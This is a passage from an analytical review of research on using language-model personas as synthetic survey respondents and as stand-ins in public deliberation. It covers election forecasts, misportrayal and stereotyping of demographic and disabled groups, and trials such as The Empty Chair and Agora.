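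Some of the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of surveys. In the prompt, they told GPT-5.4 to expect "don't know" from 18% to 35% of people on obscure policy questions and from 2% to 5% on familiar ones. That is a sensible fix for the problem in the first test, but an experienced pollster supplied the percentages. The system also depended on real interviews that would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 to collect.

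Making the model think through each profile before answering helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude changed almost nothing. Adding current news to the prompt, one way to keep a simulated group up to date, made the answers less accurate on most questions because the personas all converged on the public mood that the news described.

### Fourteen Senate races

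Verasight's test on the 2026 midterm elections best avoids the memory problem. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with polling averages from the same date and with the preliminary results.

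| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across states. An error on a margin is about twice the error on one candidate's share of the vote, so these figures are larger than they would be on the scale of the earlier tests.

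Verasight concludes that synthetic samples did not match real polls, which is true of these races but shouldn't be generalized too far. The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining scatter. The scatter was about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls, so the polls' advantage came largely from a smaller lean towards Republicans. Errors of that kind tend to affect every state at once, so fourteen races in one November are closer to a single observation of the national mood than to fourteen independent tests. In the count of winners, the polls and the synthetic forecast differed by one race.

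The polls also had an advantage because they were averages, which are usually more accurate than a single poll. But Verasight calibrated its simulated population to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, so much of the simulation's answer came from real votes and interviews. Repeating each state's 2024 result would be a useful benchmark, because a synthetic poll that couldn't beat it would have added no information about what voters think now.

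The group results point to the same problem. The synthetic respondents usually got the direction of demographic divides right, and their group estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, but they understated the size of the divides. Their errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past politics is least useful for predicting how these people will vote, so a system that relies on past votes will be least accurate for the voters a campaign most needs to ask.

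### Do models exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

Pew's test of digital twins, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), appears to contradict this. It found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, whereas Verasight's shrank them. Pew doesn't sell a survey panel to clients, but its reputation rests on interviewing people.

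Differences in questions and methods explain most of the conflict. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime, employment and values. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

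That last finding suggests a simple explanation. Suppose a model has learned that two groups disagree, but not by how much on each question, so it gives them answers 20 points apart on almost every one. It would then exaggerate a real gap of 5 points and shrink a real gap of 50. American elections produce some of the largest gaps between demographic groups, while many everyday questions produce small ones. A test based on votes will therefore tend to find that models shrink gaps, and a test with a wider mix of topics will find more exaggeration.

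How a researcher collects the answers also matters. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes to a question, and a model has learned both figures correctly.

| How the persona answers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Gives only its likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Gives accurate probabilities | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Gives cautious probabilities, halfway to 50/50 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

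Verasight collected probabilities in both of its 2026 experiments on politics, so a model that gave cautious estimates would shrink the gaps. Pew's finding that some answers looked nearly universal is more like the second row, where everyone with a similar profile gives the same answer. A single model could produce either result.

Simulated answers to economic surveys also vary much less than real ones. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a test by Dalloul and Pfeifer, who compared five models with three surveys of expectations about the economy. The models matched average expected inflation to within a percentage point. But between 44% and 70% of the human respondents gave answers more than three points from the most common one, and almost none of the simulated respondents did.

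In Verasight's June experiment, the simulated party groups were too moderate, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model did not have this problem with Black voters, young people or college graduates. Verasight describes this difference as a paradox.

The way it built the profiles may explain this. Race, age and education came directly from the census records, but separate statistical models predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote from each person's demographics and location. If people with the same demographics and location are evenly split in both party and vote, and the program draws the two separately, about half of its Republicans will have voted for the Democratic candidate. A language model given such a mixed profile is likely to give a mixed answer. Unless a later step restored the link between party and vote, much of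 the error for party groups may come from the profiles rather than the language model.

Verasight attributes about 3.6 of its 6.6 points of error to the invented attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This split is only a rough guide. Errors from the two sources can cancel or reinforce each other, so subtracting one absolute error from the total doesn't reliably give the other.

Ratto's most damaging result is that the models' answers for specific groups were, on average, less accurate than giving every group the national survey's overall mean. This comparison measures the size of the errors, whatever their direction. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement. Guessing 50% for both is wrong by 5 points each time. A model that estimates 35% and 65% correctly identifies which group agrees more, but is wrong by 10 points each time.

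Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models erased real differences in whether people could get services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. If poorer residents can't reach a benefits office but the simulation gives them the same access as everyone else, a consultation based on it will miss a problem it was supposed to find.

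The evidence on racial minorities is fairly consistent across Pew, Ratto and Verasight's first test, but the evidence on parties is mixed. Pew singled out Republicans, while THESEUS made larger errors for Democrats. There are also far too many Republicans for a shortage of text to convincingly explain errors about them. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question, so any ranking of the most misrepresented groups probably depends on the model.

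These errors are hard to correct afterwards because they differ by topic, group and model. If models always halved the gap between groups, a researcher could double the simulated gap. Correcting errors that vary requires real answers from the group, which are what the simulation was supposed to provide.

### Does knowing more about each person help?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a model the transcripts to create a "digital twin" of each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites their main result, a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the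 twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This is a reasonable way to allow for human inconsistency, but a relative accuracy of 85% does not mean that the twins get 85% of the answers right.

*Funhouse Mirrors* reports much less encouraging results for the twins that a team at Columbia University built from answers to 500 questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they copied averaged only 0.20, barely higher than when the same model had no information about the person.

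A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people's answers. Human answers are noisy, so even a perfect twin could not reach 1. But if half the variation in human answers were noise, a perfect twin would reach about 0.71.

The two results are easier to reconcile because one measures accuracy and the other measures correlation. If 90% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be right 90% of the time without identifying anyone who says no. A twin can therefore be accurate by giving the most common answer, but a high correlation requires predicting how people differ. The source of the data may matter too, as a long interview lets people explain what is important to them and a questionnaire doesn't. The General Social Survey has also asked many of the same questions for decades, so a model's training data contains much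 more about them than about the new experiments that the Columbia team used.

Telling people apart matters most when simulating a group. Someone who replaces a meeting of 50 disabled residents with their AI twins wants to know which residents would object and why, and a twin that repeats the common view can't show that. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) covers a later study, which also found that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

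Richer data helps in some settings. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) asked models to predict people's incomes and how much money they would want for giving up various goods, some of them digital. Adding detailed information beyond demographics improved the predictions significantly. Fine-tuning improved them further, as did retrieval, which looks up relevant records and adds them to the prompt. Changing the temperature or the style of prompt made little difference. The gains varied between demographic groups, so a better average again didn't guarantee a better result for each group.

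This contradicts Verasight's disappointing second test less than it seems to. In an ordinary statistical model, an extra fact about a person helps because the model has learned from real data how that fact relates to the answer. A language model given the extra fact in its prompt has only the associations from its training text, and may give the fact far too much weight. Fine-tuning teaches it the relationship from real data. Verasight accepts that fine-tuning could help, but points out that for a new event, someone would first have to survey real people.

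Even a synthetic sample with the right percentages on every question can be wrong about how opinions fit together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. They measured *constraint*, meaning how strongly a person's opinion on one subject predicts their opinions on others. One of their measures is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left against right, can explain. If every pair of *K* questions has the same positive correlation *r*, that share is

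$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 12%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives about 31%. The two populations could have identical average answers, but the second would be much more ideological.

People often hold combinations of views that outsiders don't expect. A churchgoer who opposes abortion, for example, may also want higher taxes on the rich. If a model leaves out such people, the distortion matters when a persona takes part in a discussion, but a table of percentages would not show it.

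### Why predictions of average effects can still be good

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments, not opinion polls. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, tested whether a language model could predict the results of experiments in which researchers show people different messages and then ask them questions. Their 2024 working paper covered 70 experiments on American samples, with 476 measured effects and more than 100,000 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and at 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when the model's training ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

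This result is much stronger than anything in the polling tests, even though the model is now very old. It is good evidence that a simulation can help a researcher choose which of several messages to test on real people. Harry and Feng found that personas lost every correct prediction after one neutral sentence, which is a reason for caution, but they covered only six effects.

Predicting an effect is easier than predicting an opinion because an effect is the difference between two measurements, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 46%, and a simulation predicts a rise from 60% to 66%. The simulation overestimates support by 20 points but correctly predicts the 6-point increase.

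The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 8 points and the real ones are 1, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice too large. GPT-4 tended to overstate the effects, which matters little for ranking messages but a lot for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

Averages across groups can hide errors in the effects as well. Here is an invented example with two equally large groups:

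| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | +14 points | −2 points | +6 points |
| Simulation | +6 points | +6 points | +6 points |

The simulation predicts the average perfectly but misses that the message backfires in the second group. How often this happens depends on how differently groups react in practice. If most messages move everyone by similar amounts, a model that predicts only the average will also do well within each group, so good subgroup results would not show that it can predict how groups differ. Testing that requires messages to which groups react differently.

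A national campaign could therefore reasonably use a simulation to cut twenty slogans to five before testing them on people. But if a health agency wants to know whether a vaccine leaflet will put off Black adults, the relevant figures are in the second column of that table, because a high correlation for average effects doesn't show that a simulation is accurate for a particular group.

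## Experiments that compare personas with members of the group

Polls can show that a simulated group's answers are wrong, but not whose views those answers reflect. If personas of blind people oppose a border wall twice as often as blind people do, their answers may be based on what sighted people imagine about blindness, or may just be the model's usual answer on border walls. Tick-box answers also leave out people's reasons, so they can't reveal when a persona chooses the same option as a real blind woman but explains it in a way she would find ridiculous.

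Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems in an experiment published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. They asked open questions and compared three sets of answers: from members of a group, from outsiders imitating members, and from models given an identity prompt. They counted a persona's answers as misportrayal if they were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' answers.

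### Members, imitators and models

The experiment covered 16 identities in the United States:

- Black, White and Asian people
- men, women and non-binary people
- Black men, Black women, White men and White women
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision, or with no disability

For each identity, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 members and 100 outsiders through Prolific, 3,200 people in total. They also collected 100 answers per identity from each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The developer of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had removed moralising answers from its training data.

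Both people and models answered six of the nine questions. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked about the political topics on which that kind of identity best predicted people's answers in a large election survey. For disability, the topics were immigration and climate change. The other three were judgement tasks, in which participants of different races explained whether a message was offensive and participants of different genders reworded gloomy messages in a positive way. Only the models answered the remaining three questions, which tested how wide a range of reactions a prompt could produce.

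### How far apart are two answers?

Free text is harder to compare than percentages, so the researchers used six measures. The simplest counts shared words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two answers, the Jaccard distance between them is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Immigrants deserve a fair chance" and "immigrants deserve a fair hearing" share four of their six distinct words, so their distance is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. The researchers also counted pairs of neighbouring words.

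Word counts miss paraphrases, so the researchers also compared meanings. They used a program called Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Answers with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions, and a wider angle between two arrows means a greater distance. For both words and meanings, the researchers calculated the average distance between all the model's answers and all the human ones, and the distance from each model answer to the closest human answer.

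The last two measures place each answer on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal. One compares the averages of the two sets of answers. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average movement per answer that would make the two sets match. If 10 answers out of 100 have to move from 2 to 4, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Average distances have a weakness that matters here. If every arrow has length 1, the average distance in meaning between a model's answers and a group's is

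$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_m - \mu_g \rVert^2 + V_m + V_g\right)$$

where *μ* is the centre of each set of answers and *V* is how widely the set is spread. Outsiders who all write the same cliché have a small *V*, so they score as closer to the model even if its centre is equally far from both groups. Comparing averages on the five-point scale avoids this problem, so a result is more convincing when several kinds of measure agree.

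### Which groups did the models misportray?

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about living with an identity and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the persona was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | Living with the identity (out of 24) | Politics (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
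| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On politics, the models also misportrayed Generation Z in 27 of 48 comparisons and women in 26.

These counts are higher than chance alone would produce, which is about one such result in 40 comparisons. But 18 out of 24 doesn't mean that 75% of the answers were wrong. All 24 comparisons for a group use the same 200 people, so an unusual sample would affect every one of them.

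The immigration answers contain examples of misportrayal. Besides the persona that brought up the unseen faces at the border, another apologised for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border or read statistics". Most sighted Americans also form their views on immigration without observing the border. Blind people read statistics with screen readers and Braille, so a real blind person would be unlikely to claim they couldn't.

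The counts are weaker evidence than they look. Wang and colleagues report that members' and outsiders' answers often didn't differ significantly, and when the two sets are very similar, it means little that a persona's answers are closer to one of them. The difference between members and outsiders was clearer for Black people and Black women, but these groups aren't among those with the highest counts.

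Some of the human answers were probably also written by AI. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that 8 of the outsiders imitating women had used a chatbot, but none of the women had. The figures were 6 outsiders and 2 members for non-binary people, and no outsiders and 5 members for men. Chatbot answers naturally resemble each other, so on the closest-answer measures a handful of them could be the nearest match for many of the model's answers. The check didn't include White people or people with impaired vision, so it most clearly weakens the results for women and non-binary people.

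The design also doesn't separate the effect of being an outsider from the effect of playing a part. The outsiders and the models had to answer as a member of the group, while actual members just answered as themselves. Almost anyone asked to speak as a blind person will mention blindness. Asking blind people to answer as a typical blind person would have separated the two effects.

The researchers found no misportrayal in the judgement tasks, but members and outsiders barely differed on these tasks, so there was little for a model to get wrong. For the same reason, adding an identity to the prompt achieved very little. The tasks compared only races and genders, so they provide no evidence on whether a model can judge offensive messages in place of disabled people.

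The evidence of flattening is stronger because it doesn't depend on the imitators. All four models gave less varied answers than members did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since people rated their own answers but GPT-3.5 rated all the models' answers. The measures based on the text don't have this problem, and they mostly showed the same difference.

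### Names, temperature and star signs

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the label with a name, using two names for each of four groups. Names usually worked for Black men and women, though not for Black men on Llama 2, and they helped White personas less. Names can't help blind or non-binary people much, because a name doesn't reveal either identity.

Raising the temperature worked worse. GPT-4 matched the variety of human answers on only one of four measures, the share of unusual words and word pairs, and only at the temperature where it wrote gibberish. The researchers also tried reminding the model that its identity was "only one part" of who it was. This made little visible difference, though they tested it for only one identity and one question.

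The most useful remedy may be to leave out the demographic label. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of reactions, GPT-4 produced at least as wide a range from personality types, star signs or invented life stories as from race, gender or disability. Some of the life stories' advantage was artificial because the personas kept mentioning their own details. Even so, a designer who wants twenty different reactions to an app has no reason to assign personas a race or disability when star signs produce as much variety.

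### Caricature, and newer models

All four models in the experiment date from mid-2023 or earlier. The most similar tests of later models don't include outsiders imitating the group, so they can detect stereotypes but not misportrayal in the strict sense. Most of these tests build on two methods that Myra Cheng published with different co-authors in 2023.

The *Marked Personas* method, by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, asks a model to describe itself as a member of a group, then looks for words that are much more frequent than in the descriptions of a default group, usually White people or men. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, give the formula for a word *w*:

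$$\delta_w = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1+P-c_1-p} - \log\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2+P-c_2-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the word's counts in the two sets of descriptions, *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the total numbers of words in each set, and *p* and *P* are the word's count and the total number of words in a larger reference text. A word is marked if *δ* is above 1.96. Suppose "heritage" appears 40 times in 10,000 words by Hispanic personas and 10 times in 10,000 words by White ones. With the two sets together as the reference text, *δ* is about 2.4, so the word is marked. A rarer word that appears 4 times in the first set and once in the second has the same ratio, but its *δ* is about 0.8, so it is not marked because the difference could be due to chance.

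The second method, *CoMPosT*, by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, measures caricature with two tests. Individuation is whether a persona's answer differs from the model's default answer. Exaggeration is whether the answer is more about the identity than the topic. A caricature is easy to tell apart from the default because it exaggerates. For example, the blind persona's answer about immigration is more about eyesight than immigrants.

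*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied the marked-word method to five newer open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did badly. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' texts weren't in English, although every prompt was. For other racial groups, the figure was at most 0.8%.

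Using names again reduced marked words, as did an interview format, in which the prompt conveys the persona's identity through earlier questions and answers. The same prompts also brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real Americans. This suggests a real improvement, whereas a fall in marked words alone could just mean that a surname is a weaker cue to identity. The survey had no data on non-binary or Middle Eastern people, two of the groups with the worst portrayals, so the improvement is unconfirmed for them. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did worse than a model a tenth of its size.

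Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared personas with people's accounts of themselves. They asked 126 Americans six questions about their character, daily life, values and hopes, then gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each model imitated each participant four times, with prompts ranging from race alone to a full profile including occupation and relationship status. The distinctive words in the models' answers included "heritage", "vibrant" and "resilience", as well as "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) for Hispanic personas and "Atlanta" for Black personas. The participants, whatever their race, mostly wrote about work, family, time and other people. The personas were also far more cheerful. On one measure of sentiment, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

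The prompts assigned the models a race, while the researchers asked participants only to describe themselves, so some of the difference in their answers came from the instructions. But people usually create personas this way, and the emphasis on race persisted even when the prompts included a full profile.

Newer models don't reproduce every stereotype. In *Stereotypically Yours*, a separate study from the 3,200-person experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 300 personas fill in questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness, three times each. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, the small open model Ministral-14B rated Indigenous men 32.5 points higher than White men. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between White men and Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men. But all three models tested rated Asian men 5 to 12 points more submissive than White men on a scale from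 16 to 80.

Nobody gave these questionnaires to real people, so the gaps show only that the models treat the labels differently. The size of the gaps also depends on the default group. Ministral's White personas scored 76 on aggression, compared with about 95 in the other two models, so its large gaps came partly from that unusually low score. Marked-word counts have the same limitation because they also compare each group with a default.

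### Ratings of groups

Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues presented *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested models as substitutes for people in research on stereotypes, having 193 people and five open models rate 50 groups that combined several identities, such as Black transgender women. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

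The average Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and the human ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which the researchers calculated from differences within the human ratings. They also introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares how accurately a model reproduces human ratings for different subgroups. They set the cut-off at 80%, following American employment law, where hiring one group at less than 80% of another's rate suggests discrimination. All five models scored below the cut-off for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

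These are serious errors for anyone who wants to use a model to study prejudice. But the ratings measure what people think of a group, not what its members think. A model that matched the ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' prejudices. Raters may also hide their prejudices from a researcher, which would make a model look harsher than the public.

### Disabled people online

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write 360 social media posts each as a person who was disabled, autistic, blind, deaf or depressed, or who had cerebral palsy. They compared these against about 1,250 posts from Reddit forums where disabled people write about their lives.

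| | Three models | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 96–99.7% | about 47% |
| Posts with signs of moderate or severe depression | 0–4% | 47% |
| Typical words | journey, community, grateful, proud | job, pain, doctor, school |

Words about unemployment, pay and homelessness were also typical of the real posts. The models' posts came closer to what disability activists call "inspiration porn", stories in which a disabled person overcomes adversity for the benefit of a non-disabled audience. The models associated topics such as careers and entertainment more with generic personas, which had no stated disability, than with disabled ones.

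The comparison exaggerates the gap, because people often go to such forums when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was about depression. The prompts also asked the models to introduce themselves, which invites a friendly tone. But neither point explains why none of GPT-4o-mini's posts showed any sign of depression, when 60 of them were supposed to come from a depressed person. A charity that used such personas to plan its services would learn very little about problems like rent, because most of what it read would be about community.

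### When members judge the imitation

Members of a group could be offended by a persona that copies their vocabulary exactly, or see one as fair even though it sounds like none of them. Some objections have nothing to do with accuracy. A Black participant in an experiment on African American English wrote, "I don't like the idea of AI using such language," and objected especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

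That experiment, reported in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), is by far the largest of the tests in which group members were the judges. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 LGBTQ people who use queer slang. They answered difficult questions about short videos with help from two AI assistants, one that used standard English and one that used the participant's own style of speech.

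The speakers of African American English preferred the standard assistant. They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying, but these differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The users of queer slang had no clear preference. They found that the slang-using assistant felt more like a real presence but was also more frustrating. About a third of this group's comments expressed positive feelings about it ("I enjoy being called diva!"), and about 5% called it disrespectful. One participant thought it was "making a mockery" of LGBTQ people.

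GPT-4 had produced the slang by imitating drag performers such as RuPaul, which is a narrow basis for the speech of a whole community. Some participants also pointed out that a quiz is an odd place for slang. Because the assistants only suggested facts about a video, the results don't show how people would react to an AI that expressed opinions on their group's behalf.

The interviews in *Stereotypically Yours* come closer to that situation. Twelve users of AI companions, most of them Asian or Black, chose a chatbot's race and gender, usually matching their own background. They then talked to a version told to bring up its race and a version told that it had none, without knowing which was which. Only one participant preferred the version that mentioned race, and another called its references to race "forced". But one person found that version accurate, and another noticed little stereotyping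 in it.

Some participants thought that the version with no race portrayed the chosen race better. They were evidently reading their own expectations into the answers, so their approval doesn't prove that the portrayal was accurate. Members can also hold stereotypes about their own group. The interviews included only twelve people, all of whom already used AI companions, so they are better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

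Even research on stereotypes of disabled people sometimes asks others to judge for them. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers created personas of people with Down syndrome, picked out stereotypical statements and suggested better wording. Caregivers know many things programmers don't, but their priorities may differ from those of the people they look after. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives' demands for medical treatment have overshadowed many autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma. Shomir Wilson, who worked on the comparison of self-descriptions, told Penn State that developers should have a "community-centered validation protocol" to check personas against people's real experiences.

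### Blindfolds

Researchers and designers were simulating disabled people long before language models, for example by testing products on blindfolded sighted people. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that these substitutes don't use things the way disabled people do. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) adds that disability simulations can lower participants' estimates of what disabled people are able to do.

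A likely reason is that a blindfold imitates only the first few minutes of blindness. The wearer bumps into chairs, can't find the door, and has none of the skills or tools that blind people acquire over the years, so the wearer can easily conclude that blind people are helpless. The persona's statement that it couldn't read statistics contains the same kind of error, and a designer who believed it might decide that blind customers have no use for a page of figures.

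Beckefeld and Detjen built a tool for designers that does not speak as a disabled person. A language model describes the task and the screen, the designer corrects the description, and an ordinary program then calculates how assumptions about attention or reading would affect each step. In one example, booking a hotel took 399 simulated seconds with the settings for attention deficit disorder and 373 with the generic ones. The settings are rough guesses based on published research, and Beckefeld and Detjen warn against treating the times as predictions about real people.

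## Trials of AI personas in public deliberation

People at a meeting react to a persona's answers, whereas a survey only records them. They may take up the persona's argument, dismiss it, or conclude that they have now heard from the group it imitates. The discussion could therefore be useful even if the persona is inaccurate, and a convincing persona could mislead everyone present. Few trials have put personas in front of people discussing a policy or planning a public service, and those trials were small.

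### The Empty Chair

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a three-day assembly at which 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. Organisers usually choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, but these students had signed up, and most already cared about sustainability. No staff, lecturers or neighbours of the campus took part. The assembly was therefore a poor sample of the people its recommendations would affect, which made it a good place to test a tool for adding missing views.

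The name comes from a technique in therapy, where an empty chair stands for an absent person. At an earlier assembly, students had played absent people themselves and struggled to do so convincingly, so Fulay and Roy gave the job to GPT-4o. For half an hour, groups of four or five students drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversation. The tool then worked in three steps:

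1. The model read the transcript and invented three people with a stake in the policy whose views were missing. Each had a life story, an income, a political leaning and a level of interest in sustainability, which had to be low for at least one of them.
2. The students chose one of the three and read what that person disagreed with and found missing in their discussion. The prompt told the model not to be "overly polite or positive".
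3. If the facilitator wanted, the model also wrote a question for the experts from that person's point of view.

Several of the personas were local small business owners. One objected that student enthusiasm "might overlook economic realities" and asked for partnerships or incentives to help firms adopt green technology. A student said that Tony, one of the business owners, did care about climate change but "can't afford to care about it in that regard". Another student wanted to hear from a business owner because the persona seemed to represent "people like my mom".

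The students rated the tool 6.16, presumably out of 7, for sparking discussion about missing perspectives. The questions it generated got the lowest rating, 5.42. Some groups adapted the business owners' questions, and one group asked the panel how the university's environmental policies might affect small firms nearby. But most of the generated questions never reached the panel, and students complained that they were too general or repeated questions already on the list.

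The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the model to keep its questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background. A better prompt might have produced more specific questions, but the model had little information beyond a conversation among students, whereas a real café owner could have asked about a particular delivery route or lease. One student praised the perspective of a university facilities worker, saying that such people know more about where waste occurs than the president does. That is a good reason to invite a real facilities worker, since the persona had no experience of the buildings.

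The students' average self-reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability also rose, from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the activity. Fulay and Roy don't attribute this increase to the tool, because the students had spent the rest of the day in other discussions and there was no control group.

One delegate warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by acting as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and wanted it to list missing points instead of inventing people. Others liked the life stories because they showed how an abstract concern could affect a particular person. Both reactions make sense, since the details that make a persona engaging also make it seem like a real person describing their own experience.

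One of the four facilitators suggested presenting the activity openly as role-play, since "roleplay is really normal". This is an example of *role framing*, or telling an audience what a simulated voice is, what it is for and whom it does not speak for. Fulay and Roy agree that the tool is likely to work better for starting discussions than for embodying a person or community. They didn't compare different framings, so this is a sensible inference from the feedback.

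They list four risks:

- Organisations may rely on personas as a substitute and make less effort to recruit people with different views.
- A persona may misrepresent the group.
- If its role is unclear or its contributions are poor, participants may think worse of the views it was meant to support.
- The people it depicts may have no control over the depiction.

Students in the trial sometimes disagreed with personas they found too self-interested, which hints at the third risk. The prompt required every persona to object to something, so the model would have produced a complaining business owner even if most owners near the campus supported the plan. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or university staff what they thought of the personas.

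### Was it the AI that helped?

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested whether AI-written objections help design students more than half an hour spent thinking about absent people without an AI. The study asked 45 students to improve a website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems to their city. After a first draft, one group reflected on its work, a second worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections that GPT-4.1 had written on behalf of such people. All the students then revised their drafts.

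| Average per student | Reflection only | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Both the written prompts and the AI led to significantly more editing than reflection alone, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from the instruction to think about other people's objections, which is very easy to give. With only 15 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of the AI.

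The AI's objections were at least more concrete. One was that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, and a student who had planned a chatbot to answer every question then changed it to one that passes callers on to the city's call centre. The AI also raised concerns that neither of the other groups thought of, but it couldn't show how common or important they were. Some students felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas, but Han and Martelaro warn that such a test can't replace one with real residents.

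Fulay and Roy's follow-up project used recordings of real people instead of invented characters. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interview 90 people living in the United States about the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic applicants. Then 44 students drafted policies on both issues, and GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each interviewee would support each draft. Some students could click on an interviewee and hear that person's reasons in their own voice, while the others saw only the predicted support.

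The students who heard the voices rated their understanding of other people at 5.60, compared with 4.72 for those who didn't. Their drafts also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet predicted support was about the same for both groups, at 70% to 75%. A student who heard no voices described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of a policy to make it more popular. Vague wording can evidently raise a simulated approval score, which is a bad lesson for people practising compromise.

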